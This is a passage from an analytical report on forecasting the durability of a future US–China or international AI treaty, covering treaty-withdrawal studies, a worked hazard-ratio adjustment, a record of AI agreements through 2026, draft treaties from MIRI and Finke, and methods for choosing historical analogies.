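In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019, and labelled the treaties' texts using supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people. The labels included precision (how exactly the text defines what members must do) and delegation (how much authority it gives to an outside body).

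States were more likely to leave treaties that were precise or delegated authority, and may have been less likely to leave treaties with procedures for settling disputes. Bang-Jensen illustrates this with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Burundi left after coming into conflict with the court, and Bang-Jensen attributes the exit partly to the statute's precision and the authority it gives the UN Security Council. South Africa also threatened to leave, but stayed and planned to use the statute's dispute procedure to clarify its obligations.

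This is a concern for an AI treaty, because a numerical cap on computing power is precise and international inspections require delegation. However, a low exit rate may only mean that a treaty requires little of its members, as with some environmental treaties. A precise treaty with inspectors could lose more members than a vague one without them and still restrain AI development more.

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis, directly examined verification in 29 arms-control agreements. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which records each feature as present or absent and looks for combinations that go with an outcome, in this case a life of more than 24 years. Long life went with having a nuclear-armed member, a body to settle disputes, or, more surprisingly, no verification.

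These results rest on only 29 cases, so a few coding decisions could change them. The thesis also finds that agreements had to avoid technology transfers to last, but only two of the 29 included such transfers.

The age cutoff is a more serious problem, because most of the agreements that did not fit the pattern were less than 24 years old and could not yet have counted as long-lived. Budlong also counted an agreement as still in force if another had absorbed or followed it, so a renegotiated agreement would count as having survived.

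Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification. They include the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voluntary arrangements for controlling nuclear exports that had lasted more than forty years. Most of the agreements with verification were between Washington and Moscow, and several required the two governments to limit or destroy weapons they valued. Those requirements could explain why some ended sooner.

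Budlong suggests there may be an ideal amount of verification, but does not claim that removing verification would make an agreement last longer. The thesis cites earlier work by Andrew Reddie, who found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements without verification and in those with the most intrusive inspections. Governments may demand intrusive inspections because they already expect cheating, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections cause non-compliance.

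### Whether a clause lengthens or shortens a treaty's life

A short term or an easy exit may be a sign that an agreement was already likely to end early, rather than the cause. A government that doubts an agreement will last may ask for such a clause, and the reason for its doubt may be what later ends the agreement. If so, removing the clause would not have made the agreement last longer.

Leeds and Savun acknowledge that their research design cannot separate a clause's effect from the circumstances that led governments to choose it. They argue that leaders would have little reason to choose clauses carefully if the clauses had no effect. That is a fair reason to expect some effect, but it does not show that their estimate of its size is correct.

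Strict clauses can also be a sign of distrust. Huikuri and Shim found that democracies whose companies invest abroad tended to get longer commitments in investment treaties with less democratic partners, whose promises they had more reason to distrust. They accepted easier exit in treaties with democratic partners, which kept their own options open. If distrust leads to strict clauses, comparing treaties could understate how well those clauses work. In talks on an AI treaty, the United States and China might each want to bind the other while staying free to leave, and it is hard to predict which wish would shape the text.

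When a member of an alliance formed a new alliance with an outside state, the hazard that the old one would end early was more than three times as high. Leeds and Savun suspect that this estimate overstates the new alliance's effect, because some governments look for new partners when they already want to leave the old alliance.

A clause can help a forecaster predict that a treaty will run into trouble, even if the clause doesn't cause the trouble. But negotiators who want a treaty to last need to know what effect the clause itself has. The clause is also weaker evidence for a forecaster if the negotiators copied it from an older treaty, because it then reveals less about what they expected.

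There is also a good argument for making exit easy. A government that can leave risks less by joining, so it may agree to limits it would refuse to accept permanently. Huikuri and Shim describe a consensus in earlier research that flexibility makes cooperation more sustainable, and note that flexible agreements tend to be deeper.

Easier exit could be the better choice even if it shortened a treaty's life, because it could make governments more likely to sign. As a made-up example, suppose the major AI powers have a 40% chance of signing a treaty with strict exit rules, and the treaty, if signed, has a 10% chance of lapsing within ten years. The chance of having a treaty in force after ten years is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If easier exit raised the chance of signature to 60% and the chance of a lapse to 30%, the chance of having a treaty in force would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Historical lapse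 rates cannot show this advantage, because they leave out treaties that governments refused to sign.

The argument for easy exit is weaker for a treaty that depends on two countries. Easy exit might attract a dozen smaller members, but they would not make up for losing the United States or China. A short notice period would also give the remaining members little time to prepare if a rival left to train a more powerful system.

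### A worked adjustment

Suppose the major AI powers consider a treaty that caps computing power and commits them to cooperate on trade in AI chips. In Leeds and Savun's data, alliances that included non-military cooperation had a hazard of violation 0.38 times that of other alliances. No source applies this ratio to arms control, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

The starting point should measure the same outcome as the hazard ratio. Of the 19 arms-control agreements, five lapsed within ten years of taking effect. Two of these, the SALT I Interim Agreement and the 1930 London Naval Treaty, ran to the end of their terms. The other three broke down: the Second London Naval Treaty, the Agreed Framework with North Korea and the Iran deal. The ten-year rate of breakdown is therefore 3 of 19, or 16%.

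The share that did not break down is 84%. Raising 0.84 to the power of 0.38 gives 0.94, so the adjusted chance of breakdown is about 6%. A fixed term would add the risk of expiry.

Both numbers in the calculation are uncertain. The 95% interval for 3 of 19 runs from about 3% to 40%, and the interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.23 to 0.63.

| Source of uncertainty included | Adjusted ten-year chance of breakdown |
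|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Hazard ratio only | 4% to 10% |
| Base rate only | 1% to 18% |
| Both, assuming independent errors | 1% to 19% |

The last two ranges are almost the same because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 19 agreements. Even a perfect estimate of the hazard ratio would hardly narrow the range.

The 6% is also probably too low, because the calculation treats the 16% as the rate for agreements without wider cooperation, and some of the 19 agreements included it. If half of them did, and the hazard ratio is right, the rate would be about 22% without wider cooperation and 9% with it.

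The ratio may not apply to arms control. Allies that trade with each other may already be on good terms, but two of the three breakdowns, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal, were bargains between adversaries. A treaty between the United States and China would resemble those bargains more than an alliance. A weaker hazard ratio of 0.7, which is a judgement and not an estimate from data, would give about 11%.

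Multiplying the ratio for wide cooperation by Nyarko's hazard ratio of about 0.3 for Senate approval could count some of the same goodwill twice, because governments that already trust each other may be more likely both to cooperate widely and to win ratification. The resulting 2% chance of breakdown could therefore be too low.

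## The record and draft terms of international AI agreements

Earlier agreements on AI would be the closest evidence about an AI treaty. The table lists thirteen that governments made by December 2026, starting with principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Only one is a treaty, and it had not entered into force by late October.

| Agreement | Form | Who joined | Began | What happened later |
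|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | Recommendation | 42 countries at first | May 2019 | Revised in May 2024 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Recommendation | 193 member states | Nov 2021 | Unchanged |
| Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Nov 2023 | Three more summits, each with a new text |
| Declaration on military AI | Political declaration | 58 states by late 2024 | Nov 2023 | Grew from about 30 states |
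| US–China talks on AI risk | Agreement to talk | United States, China | Nov 2023 | One meeting, in May 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration | Summit declaration | 10 countries and the EU | May 2024 | Superseded by later summits |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty | 20 states and the EU signed | Sept 2024 | Only the EU has ratified |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Technical cooperation | 9 countries and the EU | Nov 2024 | Renamed in December 2025 |
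| Statement on nuclear command | Leaders' statement | United States, China | Nov 2024 | Unchanged |
| Paris statement | Summit declaration | About 60 countries | Feb 2025 | Superseded by the next summit |
| New Delhi Declaration | Summit declaration | About 90 countries and organizations | Feb 2026 | Unchanged |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | United States, China | Sept 2026 | Channel still being set up in November |
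| US–China understanding on military AI | Oral, no public text | United States, China | Nov 2026 | Too recent to tell |

### Summit declarations

In November 2023 Britain brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union at Bletchley Park. Their declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It set no limits on AI, but the governments agreed to meet again in 2024.

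At that second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. China signed neither. It did sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

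Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which contains no concrete commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organizations as supporters. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, perhaps because more joined later.

The number of supporters of the summit declarations has grown from 29 to about 90, but safety has become less prominent. The hosts called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit. A forecaster could call this either growth or decline. Counting withdrawals would not help decide between the two, because the Bletchley Declaration contains almost no commitments that a government could withdraw from.

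### Military AI

The United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under one of its measures, states should make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. In February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a "call to action" in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined. Each summit produced a new text, so no state formally withdrew, and a count of withdrawals would not show that the two leading AI powers had stopped endorsing the texts.

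### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty in the table requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

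The Council of Europe's AI convention had ten signatories on its first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. It had 17 by its first anniversary and 21 in October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). China has not signed. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is the only signatory to have done so.

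The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. At least four more signatories must ratify, and at least three of those must be member states because the EU isn't one. The convention would take effect three to four months after that.

Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation that governments gain prestige by signing the first binding AI treaty, and that signing alone does not force them to change their laws. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new legislation. It would also set up a conference of the parties, which could gradually develop a shared view of what the treaty requires. Governments that see AI as an economic and security interest may not want that. The EU had less to lose because it already had its own AI law, which it intends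 to use to implement much of the treaty.

The convention's slow start does not show that it will fail, but it affects any calculated rate of lapse or decline, because the result depends on whether years are counted from signature or from entry into force. The fifth anniversary of signature is in September 2029, but the convention has not yet entered into force.

### The network of AI safety institutes

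Several governments have created institutes to test advanced AI models. The institutes of nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair.

Two leading members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed their names within a year of its launch. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower, more technical task, although the members had been running joint tests from the start.

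It is hard to say whether this was a decline, because taking "safety" out of the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved and so helped the network survive. Budgets and the number of joint tests would be better measures than the name. In an October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the US centre's annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. By then the US centre had changed its name again, to include the word "superintelligence".

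### Agreements between the United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their governments met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement created no means of checking compliance, and neither side has renounced it.

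The United States and China announced a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would hold its next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents", which the announcement does not define. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and wrote "in November". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the difference in terms probably matters less than it appears.

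The two governments may also have little information to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies. Even a channel that both governments wanted to use could therefore become inactive, like the zombie organizations in Gray's study.

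US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the governments were still establishing the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details. It is unclear whether this meeting was the exchange promised for November.

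Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI differ. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first says that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, then that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A drone that selected and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a third version from China's state news agency, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

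Rivalry continued alongside these talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position suggests that the United States is unlikely to sign a binding treaty soon, but it is weaker evidence about how long a treaty would last if a later president signed one.

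The new dialogue may depend heavily on the two leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The earlier talks did not continue after a change of president, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than two years before the new dialogue's fifth anniversary.

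### What can be inferred from so short a record

No AI agreement made since 2023 has reached its fifth anniversary, and the earliest, from November 2023, will do so in late 2028. The two older recommendations have already passed theirs, the OECD principles in May 2024, a few weeks after their revision, and the UNESCO recommendation in November 2026. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the organization adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave at the end of 2026.

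The five-year result is known for three of the thirteen agreements. The two recommendations lasted, but the US–China talks agreed in 2023 did not. Counting only these three overstates the lapse rate, at 33%, because it leaves out the younger agreements that have survived so far.

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates a lower five-year rate of 10%, assuming the talks ended when Biden left office, after 1.2 years. Ten of the thirteen agreements, including the talks, had been observed for at least that long. Of those ten, only the talks ended at that age, and none has ended later. The estimate applies only to these thirteen agreements, and no source publishes it.

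Even the single lapse is debatable, because it depends on when the old dialogue ended. The new dialogue began in September 2026, 20 months after Biden left office and 28 months after the old dialogue's only meeting. If the definition allows a two-year gap before a successor, the old dialogue was renegotiated if the gap is measured from Biden's departure, but lapsed if it is measured from the meeting.

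More seriously, most of the thirteen AI agreements require almost nothing that governments would not do anyway, and none restricts the training of more powerful systems. Their survival is therefore very weak evidence about whether a treaty that did restrict it would last. The nuclear test moratorium and the US–China understanding on cyber theft, which were also non-binding but committed governments to more, both failed within five years.

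### How the draft treaties would end

Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. These proposals affect what the five-year and ten-year rates would measure, but they cannot show how long a treaty would last.

#### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that amount.

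The draft has no end date. The halt is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". According to Finke, MIRI's researchers propose conditions for ending it that include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

Changing the limits would be fairly easy. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could add other powerful states. MIRI wants changes to need approval from only a few parties so that the agreement can respond quickly, because better algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective each year.

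Leaving would be much harder. A government could withdraw with twelve months' notice if it believed extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. The other members could still act against it later if they found evidence that it was trying to do so.

MIRI also considers a two-country treaty fragile because it estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with today's leading systems in a couple of years. The draft therefore relies on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting other countries' projects. If those measures failed, the treaty could lose its purpose well before year five, even while both main parties were still complying.

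#### Finke's proposal

Finke proposes a similar limit on computing power, but with a term of five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which the limit could safely rise. These would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society, and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties accepted the conditions, the treaty would enter a second phase. Otherwise, after five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

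He proposes two stages because each simpler option has a serious weakness. A date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is any safer. Conditions based on safety progress would follow the risk more closely, but nobody yet knows how to write them well. The first five years would give researchers time to develop those conditions while the limit was in force.

The parties would make the final decision, not the new organization. Finke expects some governments to worry more about AI than others, and thinks that requiring them all to agree would prevent conditions that are too strict or too lax. But one reluctant government could then block the second phase and any extension. Finke recognizes that unanimous agreement may be unlikely, and suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough.

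Finke would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to wait longer to withdraw might fall behind. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

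Finke's four-month notice period helps a member that needs to respond to an outsider, while MIRI's twelve-month period gives the remaining members more time to respond to the state that is leaving.

#### Other proposals

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. A treaty with that term could not expire within five or ten years, so it could end that early only through withdrawal, collapse or a decision by the parties.

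Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to accept audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The existing network has no power to pause development. A pause could begin and end several times while the treaty stayed in force, so counting the end of the first pause as a lapse would mistake the treaty's normal operation for its end.

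### What each design would do to a measured rate

Under Finke's five-year term, a treaty could lapse on its fifth anniversary. In a made-up example, the parties have a 60% chance of agreeing on conditions by then. If they fail, they are equally likely to extend the treaty or let it end, and half of the extended treaties end two years later. If nobody withdraws, the lapse rate is zero before the fifth anniversary, 20% on the anniversary and 30% by year ten.

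A treaty on Finke's terms ends unless governments agree to keep it, while one on MIRI's terms continues unless they act to leave. MIRI's draft could therefore have a lower five-year lapse rate even if governments were no more committed to it.

The notice period also affects the five-year rate. A government that gave notice 4.5 years after entry into force would leave after 4.8 years under Finke's terms and after 5.5 years under MIRI's, so its withdrawal would count towards that rate only under Finke's.

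Planned relaxation of a treaty's limits is harder to classify, since limits can rise either because the treaty has worked or because governments have lost interest in it.

| What happens under Finke's terms | How to classify it | What a list of dates would show |
|---|---|---|
| The parties meet the agreed conditions, and by year eight the limit is too high to matter | Success | The limit ended in year eight |
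| The parties cannot agree on conditions and do not extend the treaty | Lapse | The treaty ended in year five |
| The parties extend the treaty and agree on conditions in year six | Renegotiation | Still in force |
| The parties weaken the conditions so that they can train larger systems | Decline | The limit rose |

The first and last rows could be hard to tell apart in practice. Finke warns that companies would have strong incentives to satisfy the conditions on paper, whether or not AI had become safer. Governments under pressure from those companies might accept weak evidence. A forecaster should therefore record the conditions when the parties adopt them and check later increases against the original text. An increase would count as success if independent experts found that the parties had met those conditions, and as decline if the parties had first relaxed them without evidence that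 the risk had fallen.

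## How the similarity of two agreements is judged

Too few AI agreements are at least five years old to give a useful base rate, so anyone forecasting an AI treaty has to use older agreements on other subjects. Forecasters choose the ones they think an AI treaty resembles. Researchers usually judge that resemblance informally, though there are methods for making the judgement explicit.

### Which agreements AI researchers choose

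Finke compares a limit on AI development with START I, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol. His general reason is that AI could threaten human survival, as nuclear and biological weapons could, and that limits on it could be costly, as pollution controls are.

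Finke thinks START I may be the closest match to an AI treaty, because two rivals agreed to detailed technical limits and checked each other's compliance. He chose the Washington treaty because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. He chose the ABM Treaty because it restricted future as well as existing technology, and because both sides gave up a possible military advantage.

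Finke's appendix is wrong about how long the Washington treaty lasted. He gives a minimum duration of about 14 years, but then writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". The treaty contains no such period. Article XXIII let any party end it on 31 December 1936 at the earliest, and Japan's notice ended it on that date, 14.9 years after signature. The error matters because Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up. A treaty that ended at the first opportunity supports that advice less well than one that lasted 24 years.

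Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) chose five cases for *Governing dual-use technologies* because each concerns a dual-use technology. The cases are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. They wanted to learn how to design an AI agreement, and failures can be especially instructive for that. A lapse rate calculated from these five cases would mean little, because the cases weren't chosen to be typical.

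Other researchers look mainly to nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) does so because verification problems could make an AI agreement infeasible even if governments agreed on the rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives three reasons for using nuclear precedents: the risks are of comparable size, the record of rival superpowers building verifiable agreements is longest for nuclear weapons, and AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The last reason is about familiarity and is not evidence that the two technologies are alike.

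More than 20 teams explored such comparisons in the Alva Myrdal Centre's 2026 research sprint. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 31 agreements a single verification score, to test whether governments demand stronger checks on more dangerous weapons. The score combined features such as the number of inspection mechanisms, how much access inspectors get and whether the parties or an outside body does the checking. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the best predictor of the type of inspection was whether an agreement had two parties or many. Neither analysis measures how long agreements last, but both show that researchers can compare many agreements feature by feature.

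Researchers can disagree about basic features of AI. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab asks whether the design of nuclear agreements could carry over to AI, and describes AI development as centred on states. Fujimoto and Benz say that private companies are leading it, and list this as a major difference from nuclear weapons, whose development was led by governments. A forecaster who accepted Schwab's description would give nuclear treaties more weight than one who accepted Fujimoto and Benz's.

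#### Five reference classes and one estimate

In 2023 a forecaster estimated how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement on AI training runs once people in both countries were seriously worried about AI. The estimate doesn't cover how long the agreement would last, but the forecaster, unusually, stated the weights used.

| Reference class | Weight | Average time in years |
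|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The forecaster lowered it to about four, mainly because frightened governments would probably negotiate faster, and gave a 90% range of two to eight years.

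The weights made almost no difference, since equal weights would have given 4.6 years. Leaving out the inspection agreements would have mattered much more, lowering the average to 3.3 years. Their times run from when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement takes effect, while those for the other classes run from a proposal or formal talks to signature. Much of the difference could therefore come from measuring different periods. The five averages are also not independent, because the classes overlap. SALT I, for example, belongs to both of the first two.

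### How leaders choose comparisons

Governments deciding whether to sign or leave an AI treaty will also reason from past cases. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that leaders use historical analogies to think through decisions, not only to justify them afterwards. From declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, Khong concludes that analogies to Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu can account for American choices in Vietnam in 1965.

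In Korea, American troops had saved a non-communist government in the south from an invasion by the north. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had given in to Hitler and still ended up at war. Both precedents seemed to be reasons to fight in Vietnam. The French army's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a warning against it. The French had fought in Vietnam itself, against the same communist movement the Americans would face, but President Johnson sent troops anyway.

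*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies Khong's ideas to the Obama administration's debates about Afghanistan. According to Hornstein, leaders often choose an analogy because it looks like the present case on the surface, then treat further surface likenesses as confirmation that they chose well. They also tend to choose events that come easily to mind.

People discussing dangerous technology readily think of nuclear weapons. Far fewer remember the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, so an official could easily overlook this cautionary example of limits that a main rival refused to join.

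### Scoring an AI limit against three treaties

One way to guard against this is to write down the features that matter before choosing a comparison. The table scores three treaties on how closely they resemble a US–China limit on computing power for AI training. A treaty gets two points for a close match on a feature, one for a partial match and none for a poor match. The scores are this report's own judgements and don't come from a published source.

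| Feature | US–China limit on AI training | Montreal Protocol | New START | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential parties | Two | Several large producers: 1 | Two: 2 | Two superpowers at first, more states later: 1 |
| Rivalry between them | High | Low: 0 | High: 2 | High: 2 |
| Ease of verification | Chips can be counted, but their use is hard to see | Few factories, and emissions show up in the air: 1 | Missiles can be counted and inspected: 1 | Banned work can look like medical research: 1 |
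| Commercial value given up | Very large | Substantial: 2 | Almost none: 0 | Little: 0 |
| Pace of technical change | Very fast | Slow: 0 | Slow: 0 | Moderate, later fast: 1 |
| Substitutes | Better algorithms, which bring back the danger | Mostly safer chemicals: 1 | Weapons outside the limits: 1 | Weapons the main powers already had: 0 |
| Total out of 12 | | 5 | 6 | 5 |

None of the treaties gets more than half the available points. New START comes first, but only by one point.

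The ranking depends on which features count most. If the number of essential parties and their rivalry count double, New START scores 10, the Biological Weapons Convention 8 and the Montreal Protocol 6. If the two economic features, commercial value and substitutes, count double, Montreal comes first with 8, ahead of New START with 7 and the Biological Weapons Convention with 5. But companies earned far less from ozone-destroying chemicals than they hope to earn from AI, so a stricter scorer might give Montreal only one point for commercial value, which would put New START first again.

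Verification is especially hard to score because the score depends on what inspectors would check. Counting AI chips would be somewhat like counting missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that New START relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges, without the permanent monitors at missile factories that START I had allowed. But finding out what the chips were computing would be more like checking a laboratory. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

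Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the difference with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. No comparable instrument can show, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, whether an AI system is dangerous. A cap on computing power avoids part of this problem because inspectors would measure how much computing power developers used instead of judging what the resulting system could do.

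None of the three treaties had lapsed ten years after entering into force, so all three would support a forecast that an AI treaty would still be in force after ten years. But New START had lost its inspections by then, and the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Only the Montreal Protocol had avoided a decline, so a forecaster who picked it as the best match would be much more optimistic that an AI treaty would work than one who picked either of the others.

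### Structured analogies

A single comparison can mislead even when the two cases are similar. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, it relied only on the record of Milford Haven, a British oil port that it considered the most similar site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) uses this example to explain why forecasters should look for several comparisons.

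Their method has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, a list of the ways it could turn out.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the administrator's list.
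5. The administrator derives the forecast using a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case that each expert had rated most similar.

The researchers tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telecommunications company and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts so that experts would not recognize them, and discarded answers from anyone who did. Some experts chose the most likely outcome by any method they liked, while others were told to use structured analogies.

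| How the forecast was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, if the expert named at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| All other structured-analogy forecasts | 39% |

If the method made no difference, an advantage at least as large as 46% over 32% would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and experts who can name several cases they know firsthand may be better forecasters anyway.

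In 22 forecasts, the expert's final prediction differed from the outcomes of the cases they had listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, but the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not improve accuracy.

Forecasts based on all the cases an expert had listed were less accurate than those based only on the closest one. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling the cases, three of which took the similarity ratings into account, and each was right 39% or 40% of the time. The less similar cases may have added more noise than information. A larger set of treaties may therefore not improve a forecast.

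Structured analogies have not been tested on how long treaties last. Of the conflicts used to test the method, only the dam dispute was between countries. In that dispute, 92% of forecasts using structured analogies were correct, compared with 50% for unaided judgement, but one conflict is weak evidence. In the nurses' dispute, unaided judgement did better, with 73% of forecasts correct compared with 57% for structured analogies.

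Structured analogies also select one outcome without giving its probability. If an expert rated the three treaties as in the table above, the rule would select New START and predict that an AI treaty would be in decline after ten years. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre would need to know the chance that the treaty's limit still applied then, even if that chance was below 50%.

### Similarity-weighted frequencies

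A second method estimates a probability from all past cases, giving more weight to similar ones. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, illustrate it with Mary, a patient considering an operation. No earlier patient had exactly her age, weight and blood pressure, so she can't look up the success rate for patients who match her. But she can use the results of all earlier patients and give more weight to those who resembled her more closely.

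The formula is

estimated chance = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

Here *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred in a past case and 0 if not, and *s* is that case's similarity weight. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If cases in one reference class get a weight of 1 and all others get 0, it gives the base rate for that class. Choosing a reference class is therefore an extreme form of similarity weighting.

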